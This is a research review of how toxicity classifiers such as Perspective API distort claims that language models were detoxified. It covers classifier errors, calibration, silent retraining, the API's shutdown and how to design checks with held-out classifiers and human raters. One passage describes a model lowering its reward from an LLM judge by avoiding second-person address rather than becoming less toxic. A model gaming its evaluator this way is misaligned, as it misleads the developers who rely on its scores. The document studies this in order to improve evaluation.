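The service was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM had adopted it, researchers who wanted comparable figures had a strong reason to use it too. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it and gave each paper one category:

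| Main use of Perspective API | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for other toxicity or hate speech classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Social science research on online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering of training data | 29 |
| Critique of Perspective API itself | 18 |

The survey team searched three databases, checked the full text of 397 papers and kept 229, then found another 12 by following citations. One author assigned the categories. A language model repeated the task as a check and agreed with 80% of the assignments, and the author reviewed the rest by hand. Because each paper has only one category, the split between categories does not show how many papers used Perspective API both to change a model and to grade it. DeepMind's study did both, but the survey cites it as an example of filtering.

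### From labels to models to grades

Hartmann and colleagues argue that this reliance created a loop with three steps:

1. Researchers use Perspective API's scores to label datasets or to prepare training material for detoxification methods.
2. They train models on those labels and test them against Perspective API's scores, or on benchmarks that it labelled.
3. Perspective API grades the language models built from its own labels.

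In RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective API's scores determined which sentences entered the collection and which prompts count as toxic. If the classifier misses a veiled insult in a prompt, that prompt goes into the non-toxic group, and a continuation in the same style may also get a low score.

Hartmann and colleagues make the case for the loop in a position paper, and they acknowledge that this part of it rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search. They did not estimate how much the loop changes any model's score. One of their examples is also weaker than they suggest. DExperts, which they cite as a method built on Perspective API's scores, learned from human labels instead, so it could inherit the annotators' oversights but not the classifier's own mistakes.

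The invented figures below show how the loop could inflate a gain. A developer filters the training data with Perspective API, trains a new model on what remains and scores 1,000 of that model's outputs with the same classifier.

| Outputs per 1,000 | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 30 | 10 |
| Toxic but missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless but flagged | 20 | 5 |
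| Measured toxicity | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| True toxicity | 4.0% | 2.0% |

The measured drop is 3.5 points (70%), but the true drop is 2 points (50%). The 1.5-point overstatement comes entirely from a drop in harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. If the filter removes documents in a dialect that the classifier over-flags, the new model writes less in that dialect, and its measured toxicity falls. The toxic texts that the classifier misses don't add to the overstatement here because their number stays the same, but they now make up half of the toxic output instead of a quarter. The example assumes that filtering reduces false positives along with toxic text. If they persisted, as many did in DeepMind's study, the overstatement would shrink.

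### Missed hate and false alarms

The size of these effects depends on which texts Perspective API gets wrong. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective API. All five missed implicit hate, which belittles a group without slurs and often without naming it. For example, one sentence in the test data ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin. The problem was worst for hate against LGBTQIA+ people.

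The services also flagged too much harmless text, including replies that challenge hate (counter-speech), slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. The audit also found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. This fits both kinds of error, because a classifier that depends on such words will flag harmless sentences that contain them and pass hateful ones that do not.

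*HateCheck* (2020) gives separate figures for each kind of sentence. It started with 3,901 short test cases, mostly written from templates. It dropped the cases on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728. It tested Perspective API in December 2020.

| Type of sentence | Correct answer | Perspective API's accuracy |
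|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Hateful | 100.0% |
| Implicit derogation, such as saying that a group belongs in a zoo | Hateful | 85.0% |
| Neutral statement that names a group | Not hateful | 84.1% |
| Positive statement that names a group | Not hateful | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 28.4% |
| Objection to hate that refers to it | Not hateful | 18.4% |
| Objection to hate that quotes it | Not hateful | 15.6% |
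| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Not hateful | 3.8% |

The 85% for implicit derogation can be consistent with the audit, because the implicit sentences in *HateCheck* still name the group, so a classifier that relies on group names can catch them.

These percentages do not apply directly to detoxification studies, because *HateCheck* used Perspective API's identity attack score, not its toxicity score. The two scores can differ greatly. The identity attack score correctly passed 98% of harmless sentences with swear words, whereas Perspective API flagged all 18 such sentences in the test by Piedras and colleagues. Hand-written sentences also cannot show how often a language model would write each type.

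Jigsaw knew about the false alarms early on. In a talk, it cited the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which a model trained without precautions scored at 0.82. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw responded by listing 51 identity terms and adding Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as harmless examples, until each term was no more common in toxic comments than in the data as a whole. This works for terms on the list, but a dialect has no short list of words to balance. In 2026, Hartmann and colleagues still counted African-American English among the kinds of text that Perspective API over-flags.

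Errors also differ between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the English insult and keep the Hindi one.

### Are the scores probabilities?

A classifier is calibrated if 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are toxic, 80% of those it scores at 0.8 are toxic, and so on. Welbl and colleagues call Perspective API's scores calibrated. The API's documentation, as quoted in a user's question to Unitary (the company behind Detoxify), implies the same by explaining a score of 0.8 as meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated because they do not correspond to how common toxic text is, how severe it is or how much annotators agree.

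*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence for both positions. Jigsaw did calibrate the scores, although it did not publish the full method. Vidgen and colleagues understood the main purpose to be keeping 0.8 useful as a threshold for moderators whenever Jigsaw updated the classifier. They then tested the scores on 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 election, with five people labelling each tweet. For a tweet that scored 0.7, the probability that a majority would call it toxic was only about 0.2. The scores still ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899.

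Much of the dispute comes down to the share of toxic text in the data. Suppose the scores are exact probabilities for the half-toxic set on which Jigsaw normalised them, and that the classifier responds to toxic and harmless texts in the same way elsewhere. If a share π of some other collection is toxic, a text that scores q has a probability p of being toxic, where

p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] · [π / (1 − π)]

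| Score | Half of the texts toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

The middle column is close to what Vidgen and colleagues found for a score of 0.7. It also matches *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), in which only 50% of participants agreed about content that Perspective API rated 90% likely to be toxic.

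The match is probably partly luck. The election sample contained as many high-scoring tweets as low-scoring ones, yet even the strictest annotator called only 103 of the 1,000 toxic. The share of toxic tweets in the full collection was therefore probably well below 10%, and the formula would predict a probability below 0.2. The result also depends on who does the labelling, since the most lenient annotator found only 12 toxic tweets.

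The last column is the most relevant to a detoxified model. If only 1% of the model's outputs are toxic, an output that scores 0.9 has about an 8% chance of being toxic. Scores that are calibrated on Jigsaw's balanced set can therefore be badly misleading on a language model's output. This makes the choice of threshold important. In the election data, one candidate received 10 tweets that scored above 0.7 but only 2 above 0.8.

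### Scores that change when the text does not

Jigsaw retrained the classifier regularly, offered no access to older versions and told users it could not announce every update. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores dated from before September 2020. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but its counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

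The prompts whose scores changed most suggest that the newer version was better. "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Most of the largest rises were for prompts with swear words fused into longer words.

A 2022 design change may explain both. According to Rieder and Skop, the earlier classifier represented each word as a list of numbers learned from other text, an approach that works poorly for rare words. Lees and colleagues replaced it with a model that reads text byte by byte, without a fixed vocabulary, partly to cope with misspelled and disguised words.

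Even if the newer scores are better, comparing them with older ones can produce a false gain. Suppose a researcher had used the 2020 scores for an original model and the 2023 scores for a detoxified one. The share of texts scored as toxic would have fallen from 22% to 12%, but the entire 10-point gain would be false because the texts were identical.

A milder version of this happens when a paper scores its own method but copies the baseline scores from older work, as some of the reinforcement learning studies did. The paper on UDDIA, a steering method from late 2022, copied its baseline scores from the 2021 paper on DExperts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's published outputs a few months later, its Expected Maximum Toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. After they rescored the baselines too, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than in the original comparison. The original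 comparison had apparently favoured UDDIA because its outputs and the baselines were scored at different times.

Retraining Perspective can also change how models rank. The HELM benchmark kept the scores that 37 language models received when they were first tested. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, less than six months after the benchmark's release. The share of outputs labelled toxic changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank. The least toxic models barely moved, while OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

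Rescoring only the continuations also distorts the results. The newer version rates as harmless many prompts that the 2020 version rated toxic, and these prompts tend to lead to milder continuations. A study that keeps the old prompt labels therefore makes a model look safer on "toxic" prompts than a study that rescores the prompts too.

Silent retraining of the classifier and overfitting to it can produce the same misleading result, but they have different causes and remedies. Overfitting changes what the language model writes, so the false gain remains even when a researcher scores all the texts in a single run. Detecting it requires human ratings or a classifier that makes different errors. Retraining changes the scores of identical text, a problem that scoring everything in one run removes. A held-out classifier would not help if its developer updated it between the two measurements.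 Retraining can also hide a real gain if the new version gives higher toxicity scores.

An update to Perspective API can be a weak test for overfitting, because a model that exploited the old version's mistakes should look worse under the new one. DAPT was trained on web documents that an earlier version scored as least toxic. After rescoring with the newer version, it looked less toxic relative to the other methods than before, which is the opposite of what we would expect from overfitting. This is only one case, and the two versions probably share many errors.

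### The closure and the archive

Scoring everything in a single run will soon be impossible with Perspective API. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone product of this kind. It stopped accepting access requests in February 2026.

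After Perspective API closes, researchers will still be able to score old outputs with another classifier if the authors released the texts. If the authors published only scores, nobody will be able to correct for the date of scoring.

To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets with Perspective API between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They released 5.9 million sets of scores, covering 96% of the records they submitted. Most failures were in languages the API does not support. Civil Comments supplies about a third of the records, and the archive also includes RealToxicityPrompts. The archive does not contain the texts. Each entry has an identifier that links it to the original dataset, and a time of scoring, since the API does not reveal its version number.

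Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective API on the same texts, but not to score new text from a language model. Someone could train a classifier to imitate the archived scores, but it would also learn Perspective API's errors. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison.

### Replacements that learned from Jigsaw's data

The obvious successors to Perspective API are open classifiers that anyone can download and keep unchanged. This prevents silent retraining, but many of them were trained on data that Jigsaw released. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared seven such classifiers and noted which ones were trained on Jigsaw's data.

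| Classifier | Link to Jigsaw's data, according to Yue and Vance |
|---|---|
| Detoxify | Trained on data from Jigsaw |
| Detoxify-unbiased | Trained at least partly on Civil Comments |
| s-nlp's RoBERTa toxicity classifier | Trained at least partly on Civil Comments |
| martin-ha's DistilBERT toxicity classifier | Trained at least partly on Civil Comments |
| Dynabench hate speech classifier | None mentioned |
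| CardiffNLP offensive language classifier | None mentioned |
| IMSYPP | None mentioned |

All four classifiers with a known link detect toxicity in the usual sense, whereas the Dynabench model detects hate speech and the CardiffNLP model detects offensive language.

Detoxify's developers used data from three Jigsaw competitions, but the three datasets overlap. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, Jigsaw asked entrants in the third competition, on multilingual toxicity, to build on the data from the first two, which was about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia and 2 million from Civil Comments. Detoxify also shares at least one of Perspective API's faults. Its documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

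Shared training data makes it likely that Detoxify and Perspective API share errors, but it does not show how many. Perspective API also learned from a much larger private collection, and Jigsaw changed its design several times. With the archive, a researcher could measure the overlap by running Detoxify on the human-labelled datasets and counting how often both classifiers miss the same toxic text. Yue and Vance did not do this when they used Detoxify as a stand-in for Perspective API, which had stopped accepting new users.

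Other replacements avoid Jigsaw's labels but bring back older problems. OpenAI can change its free moderation service without changing the service's name, so its scores may drift as Perspective API's did. Open guardrails such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from a written prompt, so two studies using the same model may measure different things.

General-purpose language models have their own shared bias, a tendency to mistake addressing someone directly for toxicity. Yue and Vance found it in all seven models they tested by comparing the models' labels for news comments from Civil Comments with crowd workers' votes. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those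 with four or more. The corresponding figures for a single crowd worker were 6% and 10%.

If a judge like this supplied the reward for detoxification, a language model could lower its toxicity score by addressing the reader less often, without becoming more polite. Scoring the output with a second language model might well show the same false gain. When Yue and Vance set all seven models to flag the same share of comments as the crowd did, each still flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as harmless comments with none.

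## Checking a detoxification claim with other classifiers and human raters

Several recent studies have scored a detoxified model's outputs with more than one classifier or had people judge them. How much these checks can reveal depends on which outputs the researchers examine and whether the second scorer had already influenced the detoxification method.

### Three outside evaluators for TIDIER

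One of the clearest comparisons of scorers comes from image generation. Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *TIDIER*, present a method for stopping image generators from producing hateful stereotypes. The generator turns random noise into a picture in 50 steps. At step 46, TIDIER compares a preview of the picture with stored examples of harmful and harmless concepts and computes

m = s_hate − s_safe

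s_hate is the preview's similarity to the closest harmful concept, adjusted for evidence from the prompt, and s_safe is its similarity to the closest harmless one. If s_hate or m is too high, TIDIER goes back to step 18 and finishes the picture from a repaired prompt. For example, "A Muslim near explosives" becomes a Muslim person walking through an airport.

The main toxicity scores come from LlavaGuard, a classifier that shares no components with TIDIER. The researchers then rescored the pictures from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with two academic classifiers (MHSC and Q16) and OpenAI's moderation service. SAFREE and SLD are earlier steering methods.

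| Evaluator | No safety method | SAFREE | SLD | TIDIER, prompt repair only | TIDIER, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| MHSC | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Q16 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The full method's gain is nearly as large when measured by the other three evaluators. LlavaGuard's score fell by 64%, and each of the others fell by 59%. The absolute falls range from 0.13 to 0.26, so a figure in points is hard to interpret unless the evaluator is named. SLD's gain is 39% by LlavaGuard's scores but only about half as large, 18% to 21%, by the others. SLD does better than SAFREE only on LlavaGuard's scores.

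Kaippilly Mana and colleagues emphasise that each outside evaluator's ranking of the five methods has a correlation of at least 0.90 with LlavaGuard's, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. With so few methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90, and about 4% of random orders would reach 0.90 or higher. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gains, which is why it stayed at 0.90 or above while SLD's gain halved.

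This check could have caught a gain that depended on LlavaGuard's mistakes. It did not cover SDXL, the study's other generator, where LlavaGuard's score fell by only 32%. It also left out TIDIER's two closest competitors, which LlavaGuard scored at 0.13 and 0.14. The six expert annotators judged only the stored concepts, and no people rated the pictures.

Using LlavaGuard was already one safeguard, because the researchers could instead have reported the score that guides TIDIER as their main result. In their separate test of picture repair, that score fell by 64% on harmful prompts with the default type of repair. This suggests about twice the improvement that LlavaGuard found on SDXL, which they used for their main repair experiments. The two figures cover different prompts and measure different things, so the gap between them is not an estimate of overfitting.

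### Perspective API beside an open classifier

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, added a second classifier for another reason: Perspective API's scores change over time. They steered GPT-2 Large with a small reward model trained on human toxicity labels for about 2 million Jigsaw comments. Before each new token, the reward model scores the k most likely candidates, and the program adds β times the reward to each candidate's logit (the logarithm of its unnormalised probability). At β = 100, if one token's reward is 0.05 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e⁵, or about 148.

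The study compares an older reward model, RAD-V, which processes each candidate separately, with a faster one, RAD-Q, which scores them all at once. One version of RAD-Q was trained on the human labels and another was trained to imitate RAD-V. The table shows Probability of Toxicity for k = 20. In each cell, the first figure is from Perspective API and the second is from an open RoBERTa classifier.

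| Reward model | β = 10 | β = 100 | β = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-V | 7.7% / 22.3% | 0.5% / 5.2% | 0.2% / 2.1% |
| RAD-Q, from labels | 9.7% / 23.8% | 0.4% / 6.3% | 0.2% / 3.5% |
| RAD-Q, from RAD-V | 13.9% / 27.0% | 1.9% / 7.0% | 0.5% / 2.5% |

Measured toxicity falls sharply with both classifiers as steering gets stronger, so the gain does not depend on Perspective API alone. Their estimates of the remaining toxicity differ, though, and for RAD-V at β = 100 the open classifier's estimate is ten times Perspective API's. The open classifier may be detecting toxic text that Perspective API misses, or it may be flagging more harmless text as toxic, and only human labels could show which explanation is right.

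Both classifiers give broadly the same relative results, as Troshin and colleagues report, but the order changes under strong steering. At β = 200, Perspective API scores the label-trained RAD-Q as less toxic than the imitator, while the open classifier scores it as more toxic. RAD-Q may have overfitted to Perspective API, since the annotators of its training comments followed that API's guidelines. But RAD-V was trained on the same comments and did not fall behind. The label-trained RAD-Q's text was also less fluent at that setting (perplexity 25 against 16), which may have affected the two classifiers differently. The researchers warn that even a very low automatic score does not mean a text is safe.

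### Human comparisons of AURA

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, went further and asked people. Their method, AURA, treats every neuron in selected layers of a language model as a small toxicity classifier. They measured each neuron's AUC on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw competition, then multiplied the output of every neuron with an AUC above 0.5 by

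1 − 2 · (AUC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUC of 0.75 keeps half its output, and a perfect detector, with an AUC of 1, keeps none. The formula has no strength parameter to tune, so the scoring classifier could not have influenced the choice of settings.

For the human check, the team drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts at random and generated a continuation with and without AURA from each of seven models. Five people judged which text in every pair was less toxic and which fitted the prompt better, and could call the pair equal on either question. The first column of figures shows the fall in Probability of Toxicity as measured by the team's automatic scorer.

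| Model | Fall, by classifier | AURA less toxic | Original less toxic | AURA more coherent | Original more coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 24% | 28% | 23% | 29% | 30% |
| MPT-7B | 44% | 36% | 12% | 15% | 34% |
| MPT-30B | 39% | 31% | 13% | 16% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 37% | 12% | 10% | 39% |
| Falcon-7B | 53% | 44% | 10% | 8% | 23% |
| Falcon-40B | 38% | 34% | 15% | 14% | 28% |
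| Llama 2 7B | 42% | 37% | 10% | 7% | 50% |

On average, people found AURA's text less toxic in 35% of cases and the original less toxic in 14%. Models whose toxicity fell more by the classifier's scores also tended to have a larger margin with people (the rank correlation is 0.79). For GPT-2 XL, the margin of 28% to 23% could easily be due to chance. Suau and colleagues mark it as statistically significant, but they tested whether the three possible answers were equally common, not whether people found AURA's text less toxic more often than the original. The margins for the other six models are too large to be due to chance.

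People found AURA's text less coherent than the original model's in 32% of cases, and in half of cases for Llama 2. This incoherence does not explain the improvement in toxicity, because among the pairs that people called equally coherent, AURA's text was less toxic in 35% and the original model's in only 6%.

The team describes the human result as a roughly twofold reduction in toxicity, but paired choices cannot establish the size of the reduction. Suppose raters prefer one text when only the other is toxic and otherwise have no preference, and the two texts are toxic independently of each other. A split of 35% to 14% would then fit either a fall from 48% toxic to 27%, a reduction of 44%, or a fall from 73% to 52%, a reduction of only 29%.

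### CausalDetox and its one classifier

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on a single toxicity classifier, Detoxify, for its automatic results. The method searches for attention heads (components of a language model that pass information between words) on which toxic output depends. It picks the K heads with the highest scores and shifts their activity, with strength α, in the direction that separates toxic sentences from polite paraphrases. The labels come from existing datasets, so Detoxify was not used to choose the heads or the direction.

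The team did use Detoxify when comparing settings, recording its scores alongside perplexity and fluency for several values of α and K, the number of heads steered. For Mistral-7B on one dataset, the average toxicity score was 0.310 without steering, 0.248 with five heads and 0.306 with ten, with α = 5 in both steered runs. The main results use five heads and report the same 0.248. With ten heads, the gain would have been only 0.004. Detoxify is therefore independent of the steering mechanism but not fully held out, and some of Mistral's reported gain may be due to a lucky choice of K.

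In the study's human check, two of its authors labelled Llama 3 8B's outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which system had written each one. Average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184, or 23%. Detoxify's score for that model, averaged over the three datasets that supplied the prompts, fell by 26%. The similarity is encouraging, but the difference in the human ratings is under 6 percentage points, and with 60 texts per system its standard error is about 7 points if the samples are independent. The published averages also don't quite fit the stated design, because two yes-or-no labels on each of 60 texts can average 0.233 or 0.242, but not 0.240.

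The labelling instructions are better suited than the sample size to finding toxicity that a classifier misses. Raters must count mild and implicit toxicity, and the instructions include the example that women should obey their husbands because it is their natural role. A classifier that depends on swear words could easily label that claim non-toxic.

### Choosing a held-out classifier

Agreement with Perspective API is a good reason to choose a classifier as its replacement, but a poor reason to choose it as a check. Suau and colleagues compared seven open classifiers with Perspective API on the same texts to find a replacement. The one that agreed most, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, was the only one trained on data from Jigsaw, which develops Perspective API. The other six had kappas from 0.01 to 0.47.

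Some of those low kappas reflect differences in strictness more than differences in judgement. Perspective API flagged 55.7% of the texts, while the classifier with a kappa of 0.01 flagged 6.0%, a gap that limited kappa to about 0.10. Another classifier flagged 37.5% and could have reached 0.65, but its kappa was 0.09 because it flagged different texts. The winning classifier came close to its maximum possible kappa of 0.72. It probably shares many of Perspective API's errors, and its training data includes data from the competition that AURA's examples came from, although the team says it checked for overlap.

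The most important requirement for a held-out classifier is therefore that it was trained on different labels, ideally ones that other annotators gave to other texts. A different definition of toxicity also causes disagreements, so a researcher can use one classifier that keeps Perspective API's definition and another that changes it, and read the texts on which the two disagree.

Architecture matters because two models that represent their input in the same way may make the same errors. For instance, TIDIER encodes images with CLIP, so an evaluator built on CLIP might miss the same harmful images even if it was trained on different labels.

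The researcher should also wait until every setting is final before using the evaluation classifier. Holding out some prompts is no substitute. People need to label some of the detoxified model's outputs to measure how much of the toxic text in them the classifier catches. Correcting the toxicity estimate with error rates from ordinary comments, or from the original model's outputs, can make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

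Those labels are still necessary even with more classifiers. Suppose three classifiers each catch 90% of crude insults and 10% of veiled ones, with no false positives and with independent errors within each kind of insult.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crude insults | 80 | 10 |
| Veiled insults | 20 | 50 |
| All toxic texts | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged by each classifier, on average | 74 | 14 |

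All three classifiers report a fall in toxicity of about 81%, but the actual fall was 40%. Their estimates agree because they share a weakness in detecting veiled insults, and all three miss about 36 of the 50. Requiring two votes out of three makes the estimate worse. The flagged total goes from about 78 to 11, an apparent fall of 86%, because two classifiers rarely catch the same veiled insult.

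### What a human check should contain

A check needs to include texts the classifier scored low, to find toxicity it missed, and texts it scored high, to find false positives. People should rate outputs from both the original and detoxified models in the same session, under the same instructions and without knowing which model wrote each text. If they rate only the detoxified model's outputs, there is no baseline for measuring how much toxicity fell.

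Raters should label each text individually for toxicity and answer a separate question about its coherence. Otherwise they may mark nonsense as harmless, and the study will count it as a success. Texts should be long enough to judge. Welbl and colleagues found that automatic scores and human ratings tended to agree more on longer continuations. The study should report the number of texts and raters, an uncertainty interval for the fall in toxicity, and a measure of agreement that accounts for chance. For example, the two CausalDetox raters agreed on 87% of toxicity labels, but with about a fifth of the texts toxic, they would have agreed on roughly two-thirds by chance.

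A simple way to choose texts for human rating is to divide each model's outputs into bands by classifier score and sample at random within each band. If a band holds a share w of all outputs, and people call a share h of its n rated texts toxic, the estimated toxic share of all outputs is the sum of w·h over the bands. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of w²·h(1 − h)/n. When 99% of outputs score low, most of the ratings should go to the low band, because an error of 1 percentage point there changes the total by 0.99 points, compared with 0.01 points for the same error in the high band.

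### Cost, harm and disagreement

Human ratings are expensive. The AURA comparison took 3,500 paired judgements for seven models, and precisely estimating how often a model produces a rare kind of text takes more. Repeating this at every stage of development is impractical and unnecessary. A team can use classifiers during development, then have people rate outputs from the original and final models once. A team that cannot afford even this can publish its models' outputs so that others can rate them later.

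The harm to raters is a more serious objection. Of DeepMind's annotators, 62% at some point found the work harder on their well-being than similar tasks. Welbl and colleagues let annotators decline the task, mix it with other work and choose how long to spend on it. They paid by time rather than by item and included a module on well-being in the training. These measures reduce the burden but don't remove it. A check for missed toxicity exposes raters to less abuse per text than one that concentrates on high-scoring texts, because it needs low-scoring texts, most of which are harmless.

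People also disagree about what is toxic, and a larger sample won't remove that disagreement. But if the same people judge both models, a rater who is strict about sarcasm is strict with both, so much of the effect cancels out in the comparison. Researchers can also count toxic texts under two rules, one that requires a majority of raters to object and one that requires only a single rater. If toxicity falls by a similar amount under both rules, the disagreement matters little to the claim. Otherwise, the report should give the two results as a range.

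Human ratings can be wrong when the whole group of raters lacks some relevant knowledge. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind did not instruct their annotators about dialect or slurs that a group has reclaimed. They defend this by arguing that a language model has no identity and cannot safely use such words, though they accept that some applications would need a different rule. Recruiting raters from the groups concerned would at least show where their judgements differ from those of other raters.

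Human raters may also not be independent of the model's training. Many chatbots learn from people's choices between replies, so those people have the same role as the training classifier. If hurried workers let politely worded contempt pass, training can reward it, and new workers with the same instructions will probably let it pass too. The best available remedy is to check the result with raters who supplied none of the training choices, and to give them different instructions and more time per text. A small panel of specialists can then re-rate some of the texts that these raters passed. This makes a shared oversight less likely, but any panel will still hold some assumptions of its time and culture.

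### A reporting table for one model

Suppose a developer trains a language model with classifier A as the reward and doesn't use classifier B until the final evaluation. The original and trained models each write 10,000 texts from the same prompts. Classifier A flags 1,000 of the original model's texts as toxic and 100 of the trained model's. From the original model, human raters check 200 of the flagged texts and 1,000 of the 9,000 unflagged ones. From the trained model, they check all 100 flagged texts and 1,000 of the 9,900 unflagged ones. Three people rate each sampled text, and the majority decides whether it counts as toxic. All the figures are invented, and the brackets give approximate 95% intervals.

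| Measure | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A, the training classifier | 10.0% | 1.0% | −9.0 points |
| Flagged by B, the held-out classifier | 9.1% | 3.6% | −5.5 points |
| Toxic according to people | 10.2% (9.1 to 11.3) | 5.4% (4.1 to 6.7) | −4.8 points (−6.6 to −3.0) |
| Toxic among texts that A flagged | 150 of 200 | 45 of 100 | −30 points |
| Toxic among texts that A passed | 30 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | +2.0 points (+0.3 to +3.7) |
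| Share of toxic texts that B catches | 80% | 50% | −30 points |
| Share of harmless texts that B flags | 1% | 1% | None |
| Coherent according to people | 92% | 84% | −8 points |
| Both harmless and coherent | 83% | 80% | −3 points |
| Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.48 | 0.45 | −0.03 |

The headline result should be the fall measured by human raters, which is 4.8 points or 47%. Classifier A overstates this fall by 4.2 points (2.4 to 6.0) and would have supported a claim of a 90% reduction. A little over half of the overstatement comes from an increase in toxic texts that A misses, and the rest comes from a decrease in harmless texts that it flags.

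Classifier B comes much closer, but partly by luck, because it now detects a smaller share of the toxic texts. The training did reduce toxicity but also made the text less coherent, and the share of outputs that are both harmless and coherent fell from 83% to 80%.
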